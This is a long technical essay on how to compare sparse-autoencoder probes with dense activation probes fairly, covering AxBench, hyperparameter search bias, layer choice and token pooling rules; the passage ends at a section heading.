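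The effect of this shortcut depends on who wrote the test texts. Suppose half of the test negatives came from the other writer and the rest were hard negatives by the same writer as the positives. A classifier that detected only the writer would have an AUROC of 1 against the first half and 0.5 against the second, or 0.75 overall. It would beat the plain SAE without detecting the concept at all. Every method that learns from the training labels could benefit, including SAE-A, which might pick a latent for writing style, but the plain SAE could not because it never uses the training texts. Part of the 0.222 that labels add may therefore come from detecting the writer. Having the same model write both classes would rule this out.

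The training data contains no hard negatives, so training doesn't penalise a probe for responding to every use of the word "root", or help SAE-A select a latent for mathematical roots over one for the word itself. This is a reasonable way to test generalisation, but anyone building a real detector would include some hard negatives in the training set, and at these prices they could afford plenty. Dense probes might gain more from them than SAE-A, because a probe can adjust its direction to fit the new examples, while SAE-A can only switch to another latent. The averages don't show whether this is true, because they combine hard negatives with ordinary ones.

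The choice of concepts should help the SAE. Every concept in the benchmark comes from the description of a latent, so the dictionary probably contains a latent close to it. A company that wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack can't assume the dictionary has a latent for that. SAE-A might therefore do worse on concepts that people chose without looking at the dictionary, even though bad descriptions lower the plain SAE's score on this benchmark.

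The test on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, also had a mismatch, because Wu and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version to the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning changes the activations, so they were somewhat unlike those the SAEs were trained on. This can't explain the plain SAE's low score, because it scored even lower on Gemma-2-9B, where the SAEs were trained on the tuned model. It might explain a little of SAE-A's deficit, which was about 0.03 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, although the layers and concepts also differed between the models.

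None of these problems would be expensive to fix. Potts says the team built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and a company like Anthropic could make a new version every week.

### A reply about steering

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench with evidence that SAEs can do much better at steering than it had suggested. Steering is the other half of the benchmark, so their results don't change the detection scores.

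Steering means altering a model's activations as it generates text to push a concept into the output. In AxBench, a second language model rates each output 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall rating zero. In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, for an overall rating of 1.5.

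Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. In Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a finetuning method that AxBench includes for reference, but not as well as prompting.

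Part of this improvement comes from an easier task. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than many latent descriptions, and prompting also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used cross-validation to choose the steering strength separately for each pair from 20 values, whereas AxBench used one value for all latents. Their test also left out tags that no latent matched well, whereas AxBench requires a latent for each of its 500 concepts. Easier labels can't explain all of the improvement, though, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions. The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well.

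A method that is better at steering is not necessarily better at detection. On the Stanford NLP leaderboards, the linear probe is second at detection and last at steering. Choosing SAE latents with labels raised their detection score by 0.222 but lowered their steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. A later entry by Arad and colleagues, which filters latents by their effect on the model's output, averages 0.508 at steering on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.166 for the plain SAE. SAE latents can therefore be good at steering if researchers select them for it, which is a different task from selecting them for detection.

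*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extended the steering test to concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. The study used labels to choose SAE latents by how strongly each latent's activity correlated with the concept. No method consistently beat prompting. The setup again affected how SAEs compared with other methods. Steering moved the model's activations towards points sampled from each method's representation of the concept. For several rival methods, those points were centred on the average activation of the positive examples, while for SAE latents they were centred on zero. The study found that a good centre explained much of the advantage of the methods that had one, more than the directions they had found.

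### Repeating the detection test with clusters

AxBench's detection test has drawn less debate than its steering test. The detection leaderboard still lists only the twelve original methods, while the steering leaderboard has gained four. But Rumbelow repeated the detection test, only at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with all 500 concepts and a much simpler kind of dictionary.

The method, exemplar partitioning, sorts activations into clusters one batch at a time, without using labels. An activation joins an existing cluster if it is close enough to that cluster's first member. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. The process stops when a whole batch produces no new clusters. Building this dictionary of clusters took about a thousandth of the tokens needed to train a comparable SAE.

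Rumbelow used the SAE-A rule to detect concepts. A text's score for each cluster is the highest similarity between any of the text's tokens and the cluster's average, and the cluster whose scores best separate the 144 training texts becomes the detector. With 5,796 clusters, the mean AUROC was 0.937. At the same site, SAE-A had scored 0.911, word counts 0.931, difference in means 0.946 and the plain SAE 0.755.

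This supports the idea that SAE-A scores well mainly because it uses labels to choose a latent. Even a dictionary of 226 clusters reached 0.889, far above the SAE latent with the matching description and only 0.022 below the best of 16,384 latents. A coarse clustering of the activations is apparently enough if labelled texts are used to choose the cluster. SAE-A's high score is therefore weak evidence that SAEs in particular have found the model's concepts.

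Some of the clusters' lead over SAE-A may come from how they score texts. Similarity to a cluster's average varies continuously, so few texts tie, whereas a latent's score is zero for every text on which it is inactive. Comparing the clusters with the latents' values before the encoder sets the small ones to zero would show how much these ties matter.

Rumbelow's margin over SAE-A is also less certain than the two scores make it look. The 0.937 is the best test result among ten configurations (five dictionary sizes, each with two ways of representing a cluster), and the other methods' scores come from AxBench, not a new run. Four of the five sizes beat SAE-A when Rumbelow represented each cluster by its average, but only the largest did when the founding member was used instead, with 0.914 against 0.911.

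## Equal access to tuning and labelled data

Reporting the best of ten versions, as Rumbelow did, can raise a method's score because one version may be better than the others or may score higher on the test texts by luck. A fair comparison offers a similar chance of finding good settings for both methods and keeps luck from inflating the reported scores.

### How a larger search wins by luck

On a test set like AxBench's, with 36 positives and 36 negatives, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose a researcher tries n equally good settings with independent errors and reports the highest test score. On average, that score is too high by about

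excess = standard error × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, so the best of 10 settings looks 0.046 too good and the best of 100 looks 0.075 too good. Strictly speaking, the second figure is impossible here, because no AUROC can exceed 1 and the excess can therefore be at most 0.06. (The formula assumes bell-shaped errors, which is more realistic for probes that score lower.) Either way, the researcher could report a win larger than the 0.025 between difference in means and SAE-A, the SAE latent chosen with labels, without having improved anything.

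Real settings are never independent, because two probes with neighbouring penalties make nearly the same mistakes and are tested on the same texts. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 10 settings scores 0.015 too high and the best of 100 scores 0.024 too high, which could still decide a close comparison.

Picking the best of ten settings separately for each of 500 concepts leaves the whole excess in the average, because luck inflates the score for every concept. Picking the one setting with the best average inflates the result much less. The standard error of an average over 500 concepts is only about 0.0013, so luck in the test texts adds at most about 0.002. Rumbelow used one setting for all concepts, so such luck explains little of the 0.026 lead over SAE-A.

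Choosing settings on validation data keeps this luck out of the test score, but a small validation set can still lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on a thousand synthetic datasets of 64 examples each. Cross-validation error fell throughout tuning, but the true error started to rise after 30 to 40 steps. They found that such effects are often as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms. They therefore recommend comparing whole procedures, including tuning, and repeating the tuning for every new training sample.

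### Scores as a function of the search budget

Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make the size of the search visible. Instead of one best score, researchers plot the validation score they would expect after 1, 2, 3 or more random trials. They can estimate the whole curve from the trials they have already run:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

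The sum runs over the observed validation scores v, and the two probabilities are the shares of trials that scored at most v and less than v. The bracketed term is the chance that the best of n trials scores exactly v. For example, if four trials scored 0.80, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.92, the expected best score is 0.870 for one trial and 0.895 for two.

In one of their experiments, a logistic regression on word counts and a small neural network sorted sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 tuning trials, and the neural network had the higher with more. After 50 trials, the best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. Two honest research groups with different tuning budgets could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which classifier was better.

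Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the formula's estimates are too low on average because it effectively draws trials with replacement, so it can draw the same trial twice. Averaging over all pairs of different trials gives 0.903 in the example instead of 0.895. The error is small, but in one simulation with 25 trials, using the original formula put two neural networks in the wrong order. The corrected version requires nothing extra, so there is no reason to use the original.

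Dodge and colleagues also found that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, giving it more trials would not overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Readers often can't apply this rule because papers don't report the budget. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language processing conference, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

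Giving each method the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee fairness either. Ten values can cover the single penalty of a logistic regression quite well, but ten random draws barely sample the combinations of eight XGBoost settings. Researchers also know from experience where to look for good settings of a familiar method, an advantage that counting trials leaves out.

### What each side can search

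An SAE probe has several settings that a dense probe lacks: the width of the dictionary, its sparsity (how many latents are active on a typical token), the number of latents k that the probe uses, and the rule for selecting them. Some are easy to overlook because researchers fix them before training any classifier. Someone who tries three widths, five sparsities and ten values of k has 150 SAE probes before varying the regularization penalty.

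Choosing the latents is also a search, and often the largest one. If a researcher selects latents using all the labelled data and only then splits the data for validation, the validation labels have already influenced the probe. *Beyond SAEs* avoids this by selecting latents on the training data alone, after dividing each latent by its average value when active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the selection within each cross-validation fold. It also fits classifiers to 20 randomly chosen latents, which helps show how much the selection contributes.

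Another approach is to give both methods the same fixed settings, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does with dense and k-sparse probes. This prevents either probe from benefiting from lucky tuning, but the settings can still suit one better than the other. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead recommend giving both methods the same tuning budget, model, layer, data split and number of labels.

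Wu and colleagues tuned each trainable method in AxBench separately. These are the grids for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Settings searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | batch size, learning rate, weight decay, training length | 192 |
| ReFT-r1 | batch size, learning rate, two sparsity settings, training length | 192 |
| Word counts | type and strength of penalty, fitting algorithm | 24 |
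| Difference in means | none | 1 |
| SAE-A | none, apart from the choice of a latent for each concept | 1 |

The size of the probe's grid can't explain why simple methods beat SAE-A, because difference in means did as well as the linear probe and has nothing to tune. A fairer complaint on the SAE's behalf is that nobody searched its settings. The benchmark tested one dictionary at each site, so it shows only that difference in means beats a single latent when no settings are searched for either method.

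Wu and colleagues chose the settings using ten concepts that are also among the 500 in the main test. This is bad practice, but it can't have changed the result much. Even if they had used the same texts for tuning and testing, and all 192 settings were independent, luck would have raised the average on the ten concepts by about 0.026 and the average over all 500 by about 0.0005.

### The quiver test on 113 datasets

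Kantamneni and colleagues designed their February 2025 study to give interpretability-based classifiers and activation probes a more equal search. Their 113 datasets range from easy tasks, such as recognising basketball players, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. Both methods use the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

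The five baselines, from logistic regression to a small neural network, each got ten hyperparameter settings. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, on 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of three widths. They also got ten settings.

To compare the two sides, they used what they call the quiver of arrows, in which each method is an arrow that a practitioner could pick. For each dataset, the test has four steps:

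1. Tune every method on the training and validation data.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUROC, and record the new winner's test AUROC.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

For example, suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, scoring 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. The SAE probe has the highest validation score in the larger quiver, so adding it lowers the test score by 0.01. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.90 on validation data, logistic regression would have been the choice from both quivers and the difference would have been zero, even if the SAE probe had scored 0.95 on test data.

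With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe from the larger quiver on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. An extra option can do harm because validation scores are noisy. With 1,024 labelled examples, about 205 go to validation, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is about 0.02. An SAE probe slightly worse than the best baseline will sometimes score higher on validation by chance, and the practitioner will pick it.

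The difference is exactly zero on the other 99 datasets, so the average is a poor measure of how good SAE probes are on their own. If they had gained 0.02 on each of the 14 datasets, the average would have risen by only 0.0025. The average measures how much someone who already has five baselines would gain by adding SAE probes, which is what Kantamneni and colleagues set out to find.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the study's two lead authors, reports that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers took the higher of the two test scores. Once they had to choose by validation score, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

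### Is the quiver test fair?

Kantamneni and colleagues used test data to choose their SAEs. They trained probes on every available layer-20 SAE, looked at the average test AUROC across datasets, and kept the least sparse SAE at each of the three widths. They acknowledge this as a slight leak. It favours SAEs only a little, because they chose by an average. Even if every test set had only 100 examples, the standard error of an average over 113 datasets would be about 0.003. Since the SAE probes still did not beat the baselines, the leak makes the negative result slightly stronger.

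Other choices put SAEs at a disadvantage. Five types of classifier were tried on the raw activations but only logistic regression on the latents, where a nearest-neighbour or tree-based classifier might have detected patterns that logistic regression missed. This probably made little difference, because logistic regression was most often the best classifier on raw activations, and the average SAE probe also scored below logistic regression alone on raw activations.

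The limit on k may have lowered the probes' scores more. On almost all datasets, the test score kept rising as k increased up to 512, but the main experiments stopped at 128. A larger k would have made the probes harder to interpret, but someone who cares only about detection would have no reason to stop at 128.

Offering several SAE probes at once can also hurt, since any of them might score well on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data. To check whether this explained the negative result, they compared the SAE probe and the baseline with the highest test scores. The SAE probes still did worse. They accept that SAE probes might eventually outperform the baselines with more work, but argue that the baselines deserve the same effort.

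### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

SAE probes should have their best chance when good labels are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong training labels from 0% to 50%.

Adding SAE probes brought a negligible average gain at every training size and class ratio. They were selected from the larger quiver for up to 40 datasets in each condition, so the result isn't due to their going unused. They also had an advantage with tiny training sets. Two or three examples are too few to hold any out, so each method's settings are chosen by its score on the training data. With 4 to 12 examples, cross-validation holds out two at a time. In both cases many methods tie with a perfect score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The quiver test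 is therefore close to a direct trial of SAE probes at these sizes, yet the average gain was still negligible.

The larger quiver picked SAE probes more often as the classes became more unbalanced, but again without an average benefit. The results of AxBench's second detection test, with about 1% positives, are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of positives detected, at the threshold that maximised F1 for each method. The methods ranked almost the same as in the balanced test, and the plain SAE still did poorly, so its latents did not show the advantage that a detector with no false alarms would have had.

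For wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the quiver test because the validation labels were wrong too. They compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. Wrong validation labels don't make selection impossible, though. If a share f of the labels in each of two equally large classes is flipped at random, a probe with a true AUROC of A has an expected validation AUROC of

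0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)

The better probe has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but the gap shrinks as more are flipped. With 40% flipped, probes with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88 have expected scores of 0.580 and 0.576. The standard error with about 205 validation examples is 0.04, so the choice between them is nearly random. With 10% flipped, validation would still have been useful and a quiver test informative.

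In the direct comparison, the SAE probe scored higher on many datasets but not on average, and it did worse as the noise increased. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar in all of these conditions, although on a few datasets with clean, plentiful labels the SAE probe had a clearer advantage than it had on any dataset with Gemma.

### Too few positives to tune

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour in a language model may have thousands of harmless examples and only three harmful ones. Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam and dishonest answers as stand-ins for misbehaviour. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and fixed the settings in advance.

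Holding out positives for validation would leave fewer for training and gain little. With only two positives to validate on, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is above 0.1, however many negatives there are. Fixed settings avoid this noise, but researchers still have to choose them. Tyagi and Heimersheim chose the layer for their spam probes and the number of latents based on what had worked in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. Borrowing settings this way is a reasonable substitute for tuning if the earlier work treated both kinds of classifier equally well.

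Tyagi and Heimersheim also report results with tuned penalties, to imitate an expert who studies the few examples and picks good settings by hand. The data used for tuning don't count towards the stated number of positives, so a tuned probe with "three positives" has used more than three. If only one side of a comparison is tuned this way, it has had extra labels.

Negatives count as labelled data too. For the five best probes, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number of positives and negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. A study that gave one method all the negatives and another a balanced sample could therefore produce an AUROC gap of about 0.05 from the difference in data alone.

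When a language model wrote enough synthetic spam emails to double the number of positives, the five best probes gained 0.026 on average, about as much as from doubling the number of real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many, dense linear probes gained little more, while SAE probes kept improving. Using the same amount of synthetic data for every method could therefore favour either kind of probe, so it is fairer to choose the amount separately for each.

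### Paired tests, seeds and win rates

Datasets differ far more in difficulty than methods differ in quality, so a comparison should look at the difference between two methods on each dataset. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of datasets)

Suppose two methods' scores each vary across 113 datasets with a standard deviation of 0.12, but the differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.03. An average difference of 0.01 then gives a t of 3.5, which is strong evidence that the difference isn't due to chance. Ignoring the pairing would give a t of only 0.6, which is well within what chance would produce. Wu and colleagues used a paired test and found no significant differences among AxBench's top three detectors. Within a single dataset, a researcher can also make a paired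 comparison by resampling the test texts many times and scoring both methods on each resample.

The test assumes that the datasets are independent, which is rarely true. In Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, 21 of the 113 tasks involve recognising a two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Three more are about boroughs of New York, and another three are about US states. A quirk that helps SAE probes with one phrase will probably help with the others, so the collection provides less evidence than 113 independent datasets would. Averaging the results within each group of similar tasks before testing would be more cautious.

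Repeating experiments with different random seeds covers other sources of variation. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their Gemma and Llama experiments with ten seeds that reshuffled the data, which matters a great deal when a probe has only one positive example, since that example may be unusual. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained each of its SAEs five times from different starting points, so its averages don't depend on a single training run. Neither kind of repetition replaces testing on more datasets. Running ten seeds on one spam collection can show precisely which probe is better on that collection, but it provides little evidence about other concepts. If researchers report only the best seed, they are in effect tuning the seed along with the other settings.

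Win rates, the share of datasets on which one method beats another, can give a different impression from average scores. In AxBench's steering test, difference in means had an average rating 45% higher than the SAE's, but beat it on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. A win rate counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1, while an average can hide a few large wins among many small losses.

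A probe's win rate also depends on how many baselines it must beat. An SAE probe compared with the highest test score among five equally good baselines will win only one time in six, and a reader might take that 17% as a sign of failure. Kantamneni and colleagues report a far lower rate for SAE probes reading the last token, which beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. They suggest that the single dataset behind Anthropic's earlier positive result may have been one of these rare cases, but they could not check without access to it.

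## Which layer and which tokens the classifiers read

Each last-token SAE probe used just one of the thousands of activations that Gemma-2-9B computes for a typical text, taken from one layer at the last token. The dense probes used the same activation, but the comparison may still be unfair because a layer or token that suits dense probes may not suit SAE probes. Researchers usually choose both the layer and the token before they train any classifiers.

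### How much the layer matters

AxBench tested its detectors at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1, the method that learns one direction for both detection and steering, led the linear probe at one layer and trailed it at the other:

| Layer | ReFT-r1 | Linear probe | Lead of ReFT-r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.933 | +0.033 |
| 31 | 0.869 | 0.942 | −0.073 |

ReFT-r1 would have scored above the linear probe in a benchmark with only layer 20, and below it in one with only layer 31. The lead changes by 0.106 between the layers, more than four times the 0.025 gap between difference in means and SAE-A in the overall averages. With 500 concepts per layer, sampling error is far too small to explain this change. The layer may not be the whole cause, though, because AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of each layer's own latents, so the concepts also differ between the layers.

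For ordinary dense probes, the exact layer seems to matter less. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed a layer in advance at about 44% of the depth of three models, then tried ten depths in each. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer in every model. This is expected, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their information. However, an SAE's latents may not be equally useful at all of these layers.

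### One shared layer or a layer for each method

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because their dense baselines did best there. A reader commenting on the blog post by Subhash and Josh, the study's lead authors, objected that this was unfair to SAEs. The model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and only through many weakly related features at another. A dense probe can combine the weak features, but a k-sparse probe can use only k latents.

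The choice of layer could affect a sparse probe much more than a dense one. Suppose that at layer 20, each of 100 independent latents is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher on positive examples than on negative ones. A dense probe that combines all 100 separates the classes by 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.921. A probe limited to 16 latents separates them by only 0.8, for an AUROC of 0.714. If a single latent at another layer separated the classes by 2 standard deviations, both probes would score 0.921 there. Testing at layer 20 instead would lower the sparse probe's AUROC by 0.207 and leave the dense probe's unchanged.

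The reply in the comments was that the objection was fair and the choice could in principle favour dense probes somewhat, but that a big difference would be surprising. That seems about right. The objection applies most to the 16-latent probes, because a probe with 128 latents could use all 100 weak ones in the example. The rise in test scores up to 512 latents is consistent with many of the concepts being spread out at layer 20, but equally consistent with their being spread out at every layer. Distinguishing the two would require training SAE probes at several layers and checking whether probes with only a few latents do much better at some of them.

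Other studies have also used one method to choose the layer for all the methods they compared. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation with an early probe design, then trained every later design on that layer. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of pooling rules, chose each model's layer by the performance of a probe on the average activation. This avoids tuning the layer to the eventual winner, but it could still favor rules that resemble averaging.

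Agarwal checked for this by comparing the scores at three candidate layers per model and found rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990. These correlations are less reassuring than they look because they cover all combinations of 17 concepts and 19 pooling rules, and some concepts are much harder than others. If the same concepts are hard at every layer, the correlation will be high even when the order of the pooling rules changes within a concept. For two of the hardest concepts, contrast and causation, the layers agreed poorly on two of the three models.

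A shared layer is still the right choice when the aim is to test whether an SAE keeps and organises the information in a particular activation, since both classifiers should then start from that activation. Someone who wants the best detector has no reason to accept that restriction. The reader who raised the objection proposed expanding the quiver test to include every method at a range of layers and using validation data to choose among them.

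This makes the search larger, but probably not by enough to be a serious problem. If each validation AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, errors at different layers have a correlation of 0.9, and the layers are all equally good, luck would raise the best validation score by about 0.014 with all 42 layers and by about 0.007 with only five. Since the test set is separate, this luck wouldn't inflate the reported result, but it could lead to a slightly worse choice of layer. Five or so layers spread through the model are therefore a sensible compromise, provided that SAEs exist for all of them.

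A classifier can also avoid choosing. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) combines the tokens within each layer into one vector h_l, then combines the layers:

v = Σ α_l h_l

In one version, a trained linear projection gives each layer's vector a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights α_l that add up to 1. A dense probe built this way would have far more information than an SAE probe at one layer, so for a fair comparison the SAE probe would need latents from several layers too.

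### Turning many tokens into one score

The choice of tokens is harder to match, because there are more ways to combine tokens than to pick a layer. Suppose a text has T tokens with activations x_1 to x_T at the chosen layer. These are the main ways to get a single score from a dense probe:

last token: score = w · x_T + b

mean: score = (1/T) Σ (w · x_t + b)

maximum of scores: score = max over t of (w · x_t + b)

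attention: score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_u exp(q · x_u)

In attention pooling, the vector v serves as the usual probe direction, and the query vector q determines how much each token counts. Training fits both vectors jointly. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1.

For example, suppose the probe direction gives scores of 0.2, 2.0 and −0.1 on a text's three tokens, with no bias. Last-token pooling gives −0.1, the mean is 0.7 and the maximum is 2.0. If the tokens' attention scores from the query are 0, 2 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the attention-weighted score is 1.58.

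Attention pooling includes some of the other rules as special cases. When q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is the mean. When q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score, so the result approaches the maximum. Attention pooling has twice as many weights to fit, which can matter when labels are scarce.

For a linear probe on raw activations, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores, which lets one colour each token by its score and see how much it contributed to the average.

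The order of encoding and averaging does matter for an SAE. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1, and its value before thresholding is 6 at one token and 0 at 99 others. Encoding each token and then averaging gives 0.06. Averaging the activations and then encoding gives zero, because 0.06 is below the threshold. Averaging first therefore erases the latent, and it also gives the SAE a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

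Both classifiers should also have access to the same set of tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* calls this set the detection mask and takes the last token from within it. Where a text ends can also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues cut long texts from the beginning, which kept the original last token. Agarwal cut most passages to windows of 300 to 500 tokens, some of which may end mid-sentence, where the last token is a less natural summary.

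### Which rule works best

It depends on where in the text the evidence is. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the concept raises the score of a single token by 4. In the other, it raises every token's score by 0.3. The two simplest rules for using all the tokens then have these approximate AUROCs:

| Where the concept appears | Mean | Maximum of scores |
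|---|---|---|
| One token, by 4 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Every token, by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The mean dilutes a single strong signal, while the maximum discards most of a weak but widespread one.

The maximum also depends on text length. Among harmless texts, the highest noise score averages about 1.5 for 10 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A long harmless text can therefore outscore a short one in which the concept raises one token by 3. If positives in a dataset are longer than negatives, the maximum will reflect that difference even if the probe detects nothing. In part of the benchmark, Agarwal guards against such effects by rewriting a passage to remove the concept and keeping the lengths of the two versions within 25 tokens of each other.

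The AxBench paper describes both mean and maximum pooling, and Sadeghi and Becker interpret it as using the maximum. Anyone reproducing its detection scores should check the code to see which rule applies to each method, because the two can give very different results, as the example shows.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared six rules for spotting conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Attention pooling did best overall, by a small margin over the mean and over a "softmax" rule that weights each token by its own score. Last-token probes did consistently badly. The study suggests that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. On one set of medical dialogues, the maximum and the maximum of averages over 40 neighbouring tokens did nearly as well as the best rules, perhaps because particular words indicated the stakes. The test conversations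 were unlike the training data, so some of the gaps may reflect how well each rule transfers rather than how well it fits.

The ranking also depended on the number of labels. Mean pooling was best with small training sets, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more data. A comparison at ten labelled examples should therefore include mean pooling, even if attention pooling is stronger at a thousand.

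A probe on the last token can do badly even though the model could in principle have passed everything forward to that token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which probes models that make forecasts, gives the usual explanation that each activation contains information from earlier tokens, but in compressed and filtered form. The model doesn't need to carry forward everything a classifier could use. The study also describes covariance pooling, which records how pairs of activation coordinates vary together across the text. This could reveal patterns that no weighted average of the activations contains, but it gives the probe millions of inputs.

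Agarwal's comparison is the broadest, with 17 concepts, three models and 19 rules, one of which was identical to the mean because of a software fault. The best was a hierarchical rule that works on windows of the text, with a mean AUROC of 0.780, while the last token scored 0.764. The gap is only 0.016 because most of the concepts left little room for a difference. Six were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90, and on several others every rule was close to chance. On the six concepts in between, the window rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. Even a lead of 0.042 on each of those six would account for 0.015 of the average gap.

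Agarwal concludes that the method for finding the direction matters more than pooling, because switching from difference in means to RepE changed the AUROC by 0.15. This compares only one pair of direction methods with one pair of pooling rules. A worse pooling rule, such as using only the first token, would have made pooling look more important.

The last token works better in some studies. In all three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, it separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum did. But they had fitted the directions to last-token activations, so taking a maximum meant applying them to tokens unlike the ones used for fitting, where a high score might mean something else. A direction fitted using the maximum could have done better. The same problem would arise if researchers trained an SAE probe on pooled latents and tested it on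 the last token.

Some attention probes also have a small advantage from averaging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains three of them from different random starting points and averages their scores. This usually reduces noise, so researchers should average several SAE probes in the same way before crediting the gain to attention.

### The maximum of each coordinate

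The term "max pooling" can also mean the coordinate-wise maximum described earlier, which researchers take before training:

z_j = max over t of x_(t,j)

The probe then scores z, which may match no single token's activation.

Unlike the maximum of a probe's scores, z depends on the choice of axes. For example, if a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1). Rotating both activations by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose coordinate-wise maximum is (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the original maximum by the same angle gives (0, 1.41) instead.

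Rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged, and a linear probe rotated along with the activations gives the same scores as before. The activations therefore carry the same information, but the rotation changes the pooled vector, which can decide whether a probe works at all. For example, a second text whose tokens are both (1, 1) also has a maximum of (1, 1), so no probe on the pooled vector can tell it from the first text. After the rotation, its maximum is (0, 1.41), and the two texts are easy to tell apart.

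The coordinate-wise maximum should suit latents better than raw activations, as Kantamneni and colleagues argue. The axes are not arbitrary for latents. Latents are also never negative, whereas a raw coordinate can be informative when it is very low, and its maximum would miss that.

That is a good default expectation, but there are exceptions. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested three pooling rules on sentences about environmental, social and governance issues. The coordinate-wise maximum of the raw activations was best for social and governance content, and the last token was best for environmental content. The study suggests that the social and governance tasks are harder and depend on a few strong signals. The short texts may also have helped, since a maximum over a couple of dozen tokens combines values from fewer tokens than one over a thousand. Including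 the maximum among the baselines takes little compute, but it shouldn't be the only rule that lets a dense probe use the whole text.

### How the pooled SAE probes lost most of their lead

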